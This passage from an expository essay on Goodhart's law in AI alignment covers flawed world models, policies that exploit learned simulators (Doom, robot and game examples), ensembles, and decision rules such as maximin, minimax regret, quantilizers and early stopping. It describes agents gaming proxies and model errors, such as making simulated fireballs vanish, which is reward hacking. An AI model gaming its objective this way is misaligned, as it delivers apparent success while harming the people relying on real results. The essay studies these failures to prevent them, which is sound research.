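The agent builds the plain wall, expects 9.4 and gets −100. A flood is terrible under both hypotheses, but the last row doesn't affect the calculation because the agent doesn't expect a flood. Learning the residents' true values wouldn't help. If they do want low bills, the agent only becomes more confident in the plain wall. Being cautious about values wouldn't help either, because an agent that judges each design by its value under the worst hypothesis would pick the landscaped wall, which also fails.

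Uncertainty about the world would have helped. If the agent had given the walls more than about a 2.9% chance of failing, it would have chosen the embankment.

Searching through more designs makes such mistakes more likely. A thinner wall costs less because it uses less concrete, so it looks better wherever the world model wrongly predicts that it will hold.

### How world models go wrong

A world model may have the wrong causal structure. Suppose valleys with concrete walls have flooded less often than valleys with embankments, but only because engineers build walls on strong rock. An agent that credits the walls will build one on weak rock. A pattern can also break when someone acts on it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind-speed records to site windmills and forgets that windmills slow the wind. Their causal variety of Goodhart failure covers both cases.

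Predictions can also fail outside the range of the data. Suppose a river rises by 0.02r + 0.0001r² metres after r millimetres of rain. If no day in the records had more than 20 mm, the squared term never added more than 4 cm, so a model without it looks accurate. After 200 mm, the model predicts a rise of 4 metres, but the river rises 8 metres.

People may respond to what the agent does. Once the valley has a dam, they may build houses on land that used to flood, so a dam failure would do far more damage than one would predict from past floods. Similarly, according to the Lucas critique in economics, a policy based on an estimated model can fail because people adapt to the policy.

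As Demski noted, the agent is too small a part of the world to model all of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) observes that efficient planning in the real world typically requires approximating complex dynamics.

### Misreading why people act

A wrong world model also distorts what the agent learns about values. Suppose a resident objects to the plain wall. The agent assumes that someone who wants low bills would object with probability 0.1, and someone who cares about the landscape with probability 0.9. It gave these two hypotheses prior probabilities of 90% and 10%, so after the objection it considers them equally likely. The landscaped wall now has a mean utility of 9, against 7 for each of the other designs, so the agent adds stone and trees.

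But this resident wanted low bills and objected because of the weak rock. The agent was certain there would be no flood, so it could explain the objection only by the resident's values. After a second such objection, it was 90% sure that residents cared mostly about the landscape. No value hypothesis was missing, and the agent began with 90% on the true one. The agent went wrong because the likelihood of each choice depends on what people expect the choice to lead to.

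### A joint posterior over worlds and values

The repair, in principle, is to assign probabilities to pairs of hypotheses, each consisting of a possible world w and a utility function u:

P(w, u | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | w, u) P(w, u)

Û(a) = Σ P(w, u | evidence) u(a, w)

Here u(a, w) is the average utility, according to u, of action a's outcomes in world w. If we treat each pair (u, w) as a single hypothesis, the proof that maximizing mean utility is optimal still holds, but it also requires a correct prior over worlds and a likelihood that describes how people would act in each world.

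Suppose the agent starts with a 1% probability that the walls would fail, regardless of what the residents value. It also assumes that if the walls would fail, the residents would know about the danger and 90% of them would object.

| World | Residents want | Prior | Chance of an objection | Posterior after one objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls hold | Low bills | 89.1% | 10% | 47.6% |
| Walls hold | Fine landscape | 9.9% | 90% | 47.6% |
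| Walls fail | Low bills | 0.9% | 90% | 4.3% |
| Walls fail | Fine landscape | 0.1% | 90% | 0.5% |

Before the objection, this agent also prefers the plain wall, which has a mean utility of 8.3. After it, the agent puts the probability that the walls would fail at 4.8%. The mean utility of the landscaped wall drops to 3.8 and that of the plain wall to 1.9, so the agent builds the embankment, which has a utility of 7.0.

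An agent that kept separate posteriors for worlds and values would lose information. If the resident adds that the view doesn't matter, the probability of a flood should rise to 8%, because this rules out the most likely innocent explanation for the objection. An agent with separate posteriors would leave it at 4.8%.

The prior over worlds matters as much here as the prior over values did before. If the agent had started with a probability of one in 10,000 that the walls would fail, no number of objections from residents would raise it above 0.1%, because a love of the landscape would explain the objections just as well. The agent would therefore build the landscaped wall.

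A world model is easier to check than a value prior, since an engineer can compare predicted river levels with measured ones. But accurate predictions on ordinary days don't show that the model correctly predicts the effects of the unusual plans a search will select.

### Policies that succeed only inside the model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment from data, then uses the model to plan or train a policy. Researchers call it model exploitation when the resulting plan or policy does well in the model but badly in reality. They can measure this by running the same policy in both.

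*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation and tested it in the real game. A "temperature" setting controlled how random the imitation was.

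| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who moves at random scores 210 in the real game, so the agent that looked nearly perfect had learned nothing useful. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw an agent move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Extra randomness made such tricks unreliable. The agent's goal of staying alive was right throughout, so uncertainty about values couldn't have helped.

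### Ensembles of world models

Developers can train several world models, just as they average several reward models. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) did this in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* for simulated robots that learn to move, with a known reward function. With one model, a swimmer's predicted performance rose during training while its real performance fell. Ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 models did progressively better, especially on the harder tasks.

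Using the mean or median of the models' predictions did not prevent the policy from exploiting errors. Picking a model at random for each step worked best. A mean prediction can mislead. If half the models predict that the river will peak at 6 metres and half at 12, the mean is 9, so a 10-metre dam looks safe even though half the models predict a flood. To calculate expected utility, the agent must score each possible world and then average the scores.

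An ensemble can also indicate where a world model is unreliable. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a four-legged robot to walk using only recorded data. Five networks predicted what the robot would sense next, and the agent's reward was reduced by λ times the variance of their predictions. The variance rose along with the actual error as the predictions ran further ahead. The results depended heavily on λ:

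- At 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed when tested, often colliding with things or not walking at all.
- At 1.0, its performance in the model and in the test agreed well, and the robot walked.
- At 2.0 or more, it often stood still or barely moved.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the setup and also found that a larger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and tested reward but lowered imagined reward.

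Ensembles have substantially reduced model exploitation, but only with the right penalty. Li and colleagues say that this penalty may need tuning for each task and that errors still build up over long predictions. The five networks in their ensemble have most of their structure in common, so they can make the same errors, as reward models with the same pretraining do.

### More search, worse plans

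*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to plan with a learned model that predicts future images in compressed form. Gradient-based planning repeatedly adjusts the actions in whichever direction improves the predicted result. The cross-entropy method samples many plans, keeps the best, and samples again near those. On a maze task, gradient-based planning kept getting closer to the goal in the model but not in the simulator, whereas the cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap.

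Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that the cross-entropy method can fail in the same way. In their main task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. Each round of the search samples 300 plans and keeps the best 30. They executed the current plan after every round on 148 problems.

| Rounds of search | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
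| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Meanwhile, the model predicted better and better results. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and search method, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. One of the other six combinations used the cross-entropy method on the same maze task, where Tian and colleagues found no losses, so the two papers' results agree where they overlap.

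The model's own predictions hardly distinguished the failed plans from the successful ones. A consistency check worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match. With this check, the 30-round search solved 76% of the problems instead of 39%. The failures came partly from position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected labels solved 82%.

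### Real data from the agent's own behaviour

A world model can be accurate on its training data and wrong in the situations a new policy creates. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game with ten heroes and tested it in the real game against the program supplied with the game. In early runs, the policy's real wins rose to about 30 in 60 games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the model tracked this collapse. The policy was learning to avoid fights, partly because the model rewarded safe play too highly.

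The model predicted the right number of fallen towers on its original data, but 1.79 times the actual number on games played by the final policy. Retraining it on the policy's recent games reduced this ratio to 1.16. To isolate the effect on play, Kieto trained the same starting policy in both versions of the model. The policy won 49.0% of real games after training in the original model and 58.2% after training in the retrained one. The full system, which also penalized the policy for straying from the version with the best record in real games, won 70.2%. All these wins came from one side of the map. The supplied program also never won from the other side when it played against itself.

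Experiments with robot arms gave a similar result. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained policies inside a model that generates video. Success in the model kept rising while success in the test environment lagged behind. When the model's training data consisted of 2,500 recorded attempts by the original policy, the trained policy succeeded 77.5% of the time on two groups of tasks. It succeeded 82.5% of the time when 1,000 of those attempts came from the partly trained policy instead.

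Retraining a model on the results of its own plans doesn't always help. When Agrawal and colleagues tried this, gradient-based planning did not improve. It did improve when they trained the model on data with small changes chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible.

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the world model unchanged and trained a second network to estimate how unreliable each generated video was, then reduced the reward accordingly. Average success rose to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for their simplified version of WoVR and 48.7% before any training in the world model. The simplified WoVR did better on one of the three groups of tasks.

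### How far ahead the agent plans

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if policies can vary continuously, any two world models that don't rank all policies in the same order will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The only exception is when all policies are equally good under one of the models. The theorem doesn't imply that the reversal is large, or that a planner will act on it.

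To limit large reversals, the paper derives a safe planning horizon. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. No two policies can be ranked in opposite orders by more than ε on both sides if the agent looks no further ahead than

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For ε = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of 1% per step is safe in this sense for 11 steps. To plan about 100 steps ahead, the agent needs a model with an error of 0.01% per step.

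Agents that plan a short way ahead and replan after every step can do well with imperfect models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested such an agent on swinging a jointed pendulum upright and found little difference between predicted and actual rewards. Replanning works there because each step reveals errors while the agent can still correct them. But choosing a dam commits the valley for decades, and weak rock may not show until the reservoir is full.

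## Does another decision rule do better when the prior may be wrong?

By an agent's own probabilities, no action is better than the one with the highest mean utility. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski sums up the case for averaging as the claim that, once we have quantified our uncertainty about utility functions, every other rule is "decision-theoretically sub-optimal". But designers who suspect that the agent's probabilities are wrong have no reason to judge a rule by them alone. They can also ask how well the rule does under other probabilities, and how much expected utility it gives up if the agent's prior was right.

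The table extends the ten-hypothesis example with two more options, a compromise (action C) and doing nothing. The last three columns show the numbers that three other decision rules use.

| Action | Utility under nine hypotheses | Utility under the tenth | Mean utility | Lowest utility | Largest regret | Lowest mean if the tenth has a 5–20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −50 | 4 | −50 | 53 | −2 |
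| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

### Maximin

A maximin agent takes the action with the highest worst-case utility across the hypotheses. Here that is B, which is worth 3 whichever hypothesis is true, regardless of their probabilities. If the prior was right, B's expected utility is 1 below the maximum.

In other cases the loss has no limit. Armstrong shows this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* with the model in which some quantities may be necessary, so that all ordinary value disappears if one falls below zero. Suppose ordinary value is a million, and one of these quantities has already fallen below zero. Utility is then zero under every hypothesis that makes this quantity necessary. Now suppose a plan would cut ordinary value to 1 in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of lifting the quantity above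 zero. The plan raises the lowest expected utility from zero to a billionth, so the maximin agent accepts it, and would do so even if ordinary value were a trillion.

Armstrong concedes that the comparison was a little unfair, because the averaged utility function was constructed carefully, while the maximin version just took the minimum over the same hypotheses. With equal effort, the two would look more alike. Armstrong suspects, without a full proof, that averaging can always do at least as well as maximin, because any argument for caution can be included in the utilities. But designers can include it only if they can say what they are worried about and how bad it would be, which they can't do if they know only that their prior is unreliable.

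Maximin also depends on the zero point of each hypothesis's utility scale. If we add 60 to every utility under the tenth hypothesis, the differences between the actions stay the same, and every action's mean utility rises by 6. But A's lowest utility is now 10, compared with 4 for C and 3 for B, so the maximin agent switches to A.

### Minimax regret

An action's regret under a hypothesis is how much less it is worth than the best action under that hypothesis. Under the tenth hypothesis, for example, A is worth −50 and B is worth 3, so A's regret is 53. The minimax regret rule picks C, the action whose largest regret is smallest.

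An action's largest regret limits its expected loss under every prior. For a chosen action a and any other action b,

Σ P(u) [u(b) − u(a)] ≤ Σ P(u) × (regret of a under u) ≤ largest regret of a

So C's mean utility is never more than 6 below that of any other action, whatever the right probabilities are. If the agent's own prior was right, C's mean utility is only 0.4 below that of the best action.

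One drawback is that removing an option the agent rejects can change its choice. Without A, the largest regret is 3 for C and 1 for B, so the agent switches from C to B.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used the rule to train agents. Their example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, and rewards run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that comes within 0.01 of the maximum average reward may produce such a mouse. It could get nothing in mazes where the cheese is always elsewhere. The researchers prove that a policy within 0.01 of the smallest possible maximum regret loses at most 0.01 on any mixture of the mazes. In their experiments, training methods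 that look for mazes with high regret were more robust than standard training, but did not always find such a policy.

The theorem assumes that the mouse can see which maze it is in and that the designers can reward it correctly in rare mazes. An agent that is unsure about values can't see which hypothesis is true, so it can't eliminate regret.

### Sets of priors

Designers who can't settle on one probability may still be able to give a range. The agent can then calculate each action's mean utility under every prior in the range and take the action whose lowest mean is highest. Statisticians, who work with losses, call this rule Γ-minimax, where Γ is the set of priors. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places it between maximizing the mean, which it reduces to when Γ contains a single prior, and maximin, which it reduces to when Γ contains all possible priors.

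If the tenth hypothesis has a probability between 5% and 20%, the agent picks C and can expect at least 3.2. If the set contains the correct prior and every other prior in it is within a total variation distance δ of that prior, the agent loses at most δ times the range of utilities. This is half the limit for an agent with one wrong prior at distance δ. The limit holds because the chosen action's mean utility under the correct prior is at least its lowest mean across the set, which is at least the lowest mean of the truly best action. The best action's lowest mean is at most δ times the range below its mean under the correct prior.

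An ordinary maximizer that gave the tenth hypothesis a probability of 20% would also choose C. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* proves that, under fairly weak conditions, if the set includes all averages of its members, the robust choice is also the best choice under some prior in the set or on its edge. That prior depends on the available actions. If the tenth hypothesis were the favourable one, the robust agent would act as if its probability were 5%.

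*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that judging options by their worst prior may favor one plan before the evidence arrives and a different action after the agent has updated every prior. Suppose the factory official thinks the probability that customers want quality is between 20% and 80%. The official could plan to make sturdy shoes after a sturdy sale and tiny shoes after a flimsy one. This plan has a mean utility of at least 8.08 under every prior in the range, compared with 7 for always making the mixture. But after a sturdy sale, the range for quality becomes 50% to 94%. At 50%, sturdy shoes have a mean utility of only 6, so the official makes the mixture. The same thing happens after a flimsy sale, so an official who applies the rule after each sale gains nothing from the evidence.

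The set may also leave out the right prior. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, observe that taking the worst case over a set does nothing about this possibility. They propose a rule that also considers priors outside the set, but with a penalty that grows with their distance from it:

V(a) = min over p of {mean utility of a under p + λ × min over q in the set of KL(p‖q)}

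*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the members of the set as models that the agent is prepared to defend on substantive grounds, such as theory or evidence. The agent considers the other priors p only as a precaution. A smaller λ means the agent is more afraid that the whole set is wrong. With the range of 5% to 20%, C is worth 3.19 when λ is 100, so the agent still prefers it to B. When λ is 5, C is worth 2.90 and the agent switches to B. However, the KL divergence is infinite if p gives weight to something that every prior in the set rules out, so the penalty does not protect against leaving out a value that none of the hypotheses includes.

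### Opponents and randomization

If an agent's probabilities are fixed, it can't gain by choosing at random. Demski argues that it can gain when another agent exploits its choice, because the solution in game theory is often a mixed strategy, in which an agent picks actions at random with set probabilities.

A commenter on Armstrong's 2021 post gave the example of a driver whose opponent has mined some of the roads. Suppose there are three roads and one mine. If the driver works out which road is safest and takes it, an opponent who can follow the same reasoning will mine that road. If the driver picks at random, the chance of hitting the mine is one in three wherever the opponent puts it. The commenter noted that the driver finds this strategy by looking for the worst possible distribution of mines, much as a maximin agent would.

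Demski accepts that Bayesians can reason about opponents in this way, but the simple argument for averaging doesn't include such reasoning. The problem may also arise without a human opponent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks whether we can trust a prior to reveal the flaws in plans that a search selected because they looked good under that same prior.

Randomizing can also improve the worst case when nobody is trying to cause harm. An agent that takes A with probability 5.4% and C otherwise has an expected regret of at most 5.7, compared with 6 for C alone. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) gives the general theorem. With finitely many hypotheses, some prior is the hardest to face, and the best worst-case rule does no worse under any hypothesis than the best rule for that prior does on average under it. The theorem fails if the agent can't randomize.

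### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution D over actions, such as how often people would take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of D's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D.

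The quantilizer gives no action a probability Q(a) above D(a)/q, because it multiplies the probabilities of the actions it keeps by 1/q and drops the rest. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = E_D[c]/q

If c is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. A risk of one in a million under D therefore becomes at most one in ten thousand at q = 0.01. The designers don't need to know which actions are dangerous or why.

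No other rule with this guarantee has a higher estimated utility than the quantilizer. A rule that gave an action a more probability than D(a)/q would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. Estimated utility is therefore highest when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as this limit allows, which is how the quantilizer assigns it.

The guarantee costs something if the estimates were right. Suppose the estimated utilities of actions drawn from D follow a normal distribution.

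| q | Limit on a risk that is one in a million under D | Average estimated utility, in standard deviations above D's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 |

A maximizer that searched a million draws from D would reach about 4.86. The gap could be much larger if people would never take the best actions, because a quantilizer never takes those either.

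If the agent overrates actions from D by at most c on average, *Embedded Agency* suggests choosing an acceptable risk r and setting q to c/r. An agent with more accurate estimates can then safely optimize harder, which Demski finds appealing. But it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how to estimate c. Lowering q may also seem to keep improving the results until the agent suddenly fails.

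The assumption that costs are never negative matters too. Suppose the agent overrates half of D's actions by 100 and underrates the other half by 100. Its average error under D is zero, but at q = 0.5 it may pick only overrated actions and fall 100 short of its estimate. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a weaker guarantee survives if there is a limit to how much the agent underrates actions. Without limits on the errors, only imitation (sampling from D itself) has a guarantee. If there is a limit only to how much the agent overrates actions, either maximizing or imitation has the best guarantee. The limit on the probability of a catastrophe still holds in all these cases, because a probability can't be negative.

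Carey also tested quantilizers on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed proxy. The quantilizers beat maximizers on all three tasks. They did much better than imitation on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

Repeated use weakens the protection. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately at q = 0.1, a disaster that requires a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. A risk of one in a trillion could rise to 1%. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that their costs are independent. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. MIRI is more hopeful that the agent won't hand its task to a maximizer,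 since a quantilizer will rarely do so if this is very unlikely under D.

### The rules compared

Suppose people facing the choice in the first table would take A 1% of the time, B 30% and C 29%, and would otherwise do nothing. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer that ranks actions by mean utility takes A 10% of the time and C 90%. The next table gives each rule's expected utility as the correct probability of the tenth hypothesis varies, while the agent still believes it is 10%.

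| Rule | Choice | Correct probability 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | A | 10 | 4 | −2 | −20 |
| Maximin | B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimax regret, or a range of 5–20% | C | 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | A or C | 4.6 | 3.64 | 2.68 | −0.2 |

Maximizing the mean is best when the correct probability is below about 10.7%. If it is 20%, every other rule does better by more than 4 points. The quantilizer does well near the agent's own estimate, but people take the dangerous action, A, 1% of the time, and the quantilizer is ten times as likely to take it.

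### Priors over errors

To choose between these rules, designers need some idea of how wrong the prior is likely to be. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the correct probability is 10%, and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The weighted average is 14%, and at 14% C has the highest mean utility. If they choose C for this reason, they are again maximizing a mean, under a new prior that includes their doubts about the old one.

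But the new prior may also be wrong, and so may a prior over its errors. The *AISC team report* notes that every further level of Bayesian reasoning leaves a Goodhart problem one level above it. The team doubted that a second look would help, since the first estimate should already contain everything the agent knows. Designers often leave something out, though, so a second look may still be worthwhile, as it was here, but it can't make the result trustworthy by itself.

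An agent can use a set of priors instead of averaging its doubts into a single prior. With a range from 5% to 15%, the agent picks C, although it would pick A if it averaged the two ends. But someone still has to choose 15% as the upper limit, and that choice can also be doubted. The designers end this regress by no longer questioning their choices, and no proof shows that they were right to stop there.

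A quantilizer also depends on a judgement about how risky it is to act as D describes, but that judgement is easier to check against experience. If people have acted this way three million times without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million per action. This holds only if the new situations resemble the old ones and any catastrophe would have shown up by now. The AI Safety Camp team also considered such "soft" optimizers as a fallback, but was still working on tests of them when it published its report.

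### Stopping when results get worse

Another option is to optimize an imperfect objective and stop before it does harm. In one version, which Neth calls "chill optimization", you build the best proxy you can, optimize it until true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better one.

In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the world starts with 3 of each. Suppose a robot that maximizes happiness first uses up the spare resources and only then sacrifices beauty. True utility rises from 6 to about 6.58 before it starts to fall. If people stop the robot there, true utility is close to its maximum of 6.64, rather than the 4.25 it would reach if the robot continued.

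This method requires people to notice whether things are getting better or worse, but not to measure by how much. Neth points out that the damage may appear only after a delay, and that a decline may have other causes, such as a natural disaster. The AI system must also let people switch it off. Even if both conditions hold, true utility may fall from the first step, so the method can't guarantee an improvement on the starting point.

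Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a stopping rule that doesn't require observing true utility. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. A policy's total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The designers must supply an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction.

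If a step of the optimization makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy reward rises at a rate proportional to cos φ. The true reward's direction may be up to θ further away, so the step could lower the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. The agent therefore stops when its rate of improvement on the proxy drops below sin θ times the highest possible rate. That threshold is 50% of the highest possible rate if θ is 30°, and about 87% if θ is 60°.

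In their simulations, optimizing the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is a form of maximin over all reward functions within θ of the proxy, so the agent stops as soon as reward might fall under one of them, even though it would still rise under most of the others.

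This method stops the search before the agent acts, so designers could use it for an irreversible choice, whereas with chill optimization they would learn that a dam was badly placed only after the flood. But if the real angle is larger than θ, the outcome can be as bad as if the agent had never stopped. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from occasional expert judgements of the true reward.
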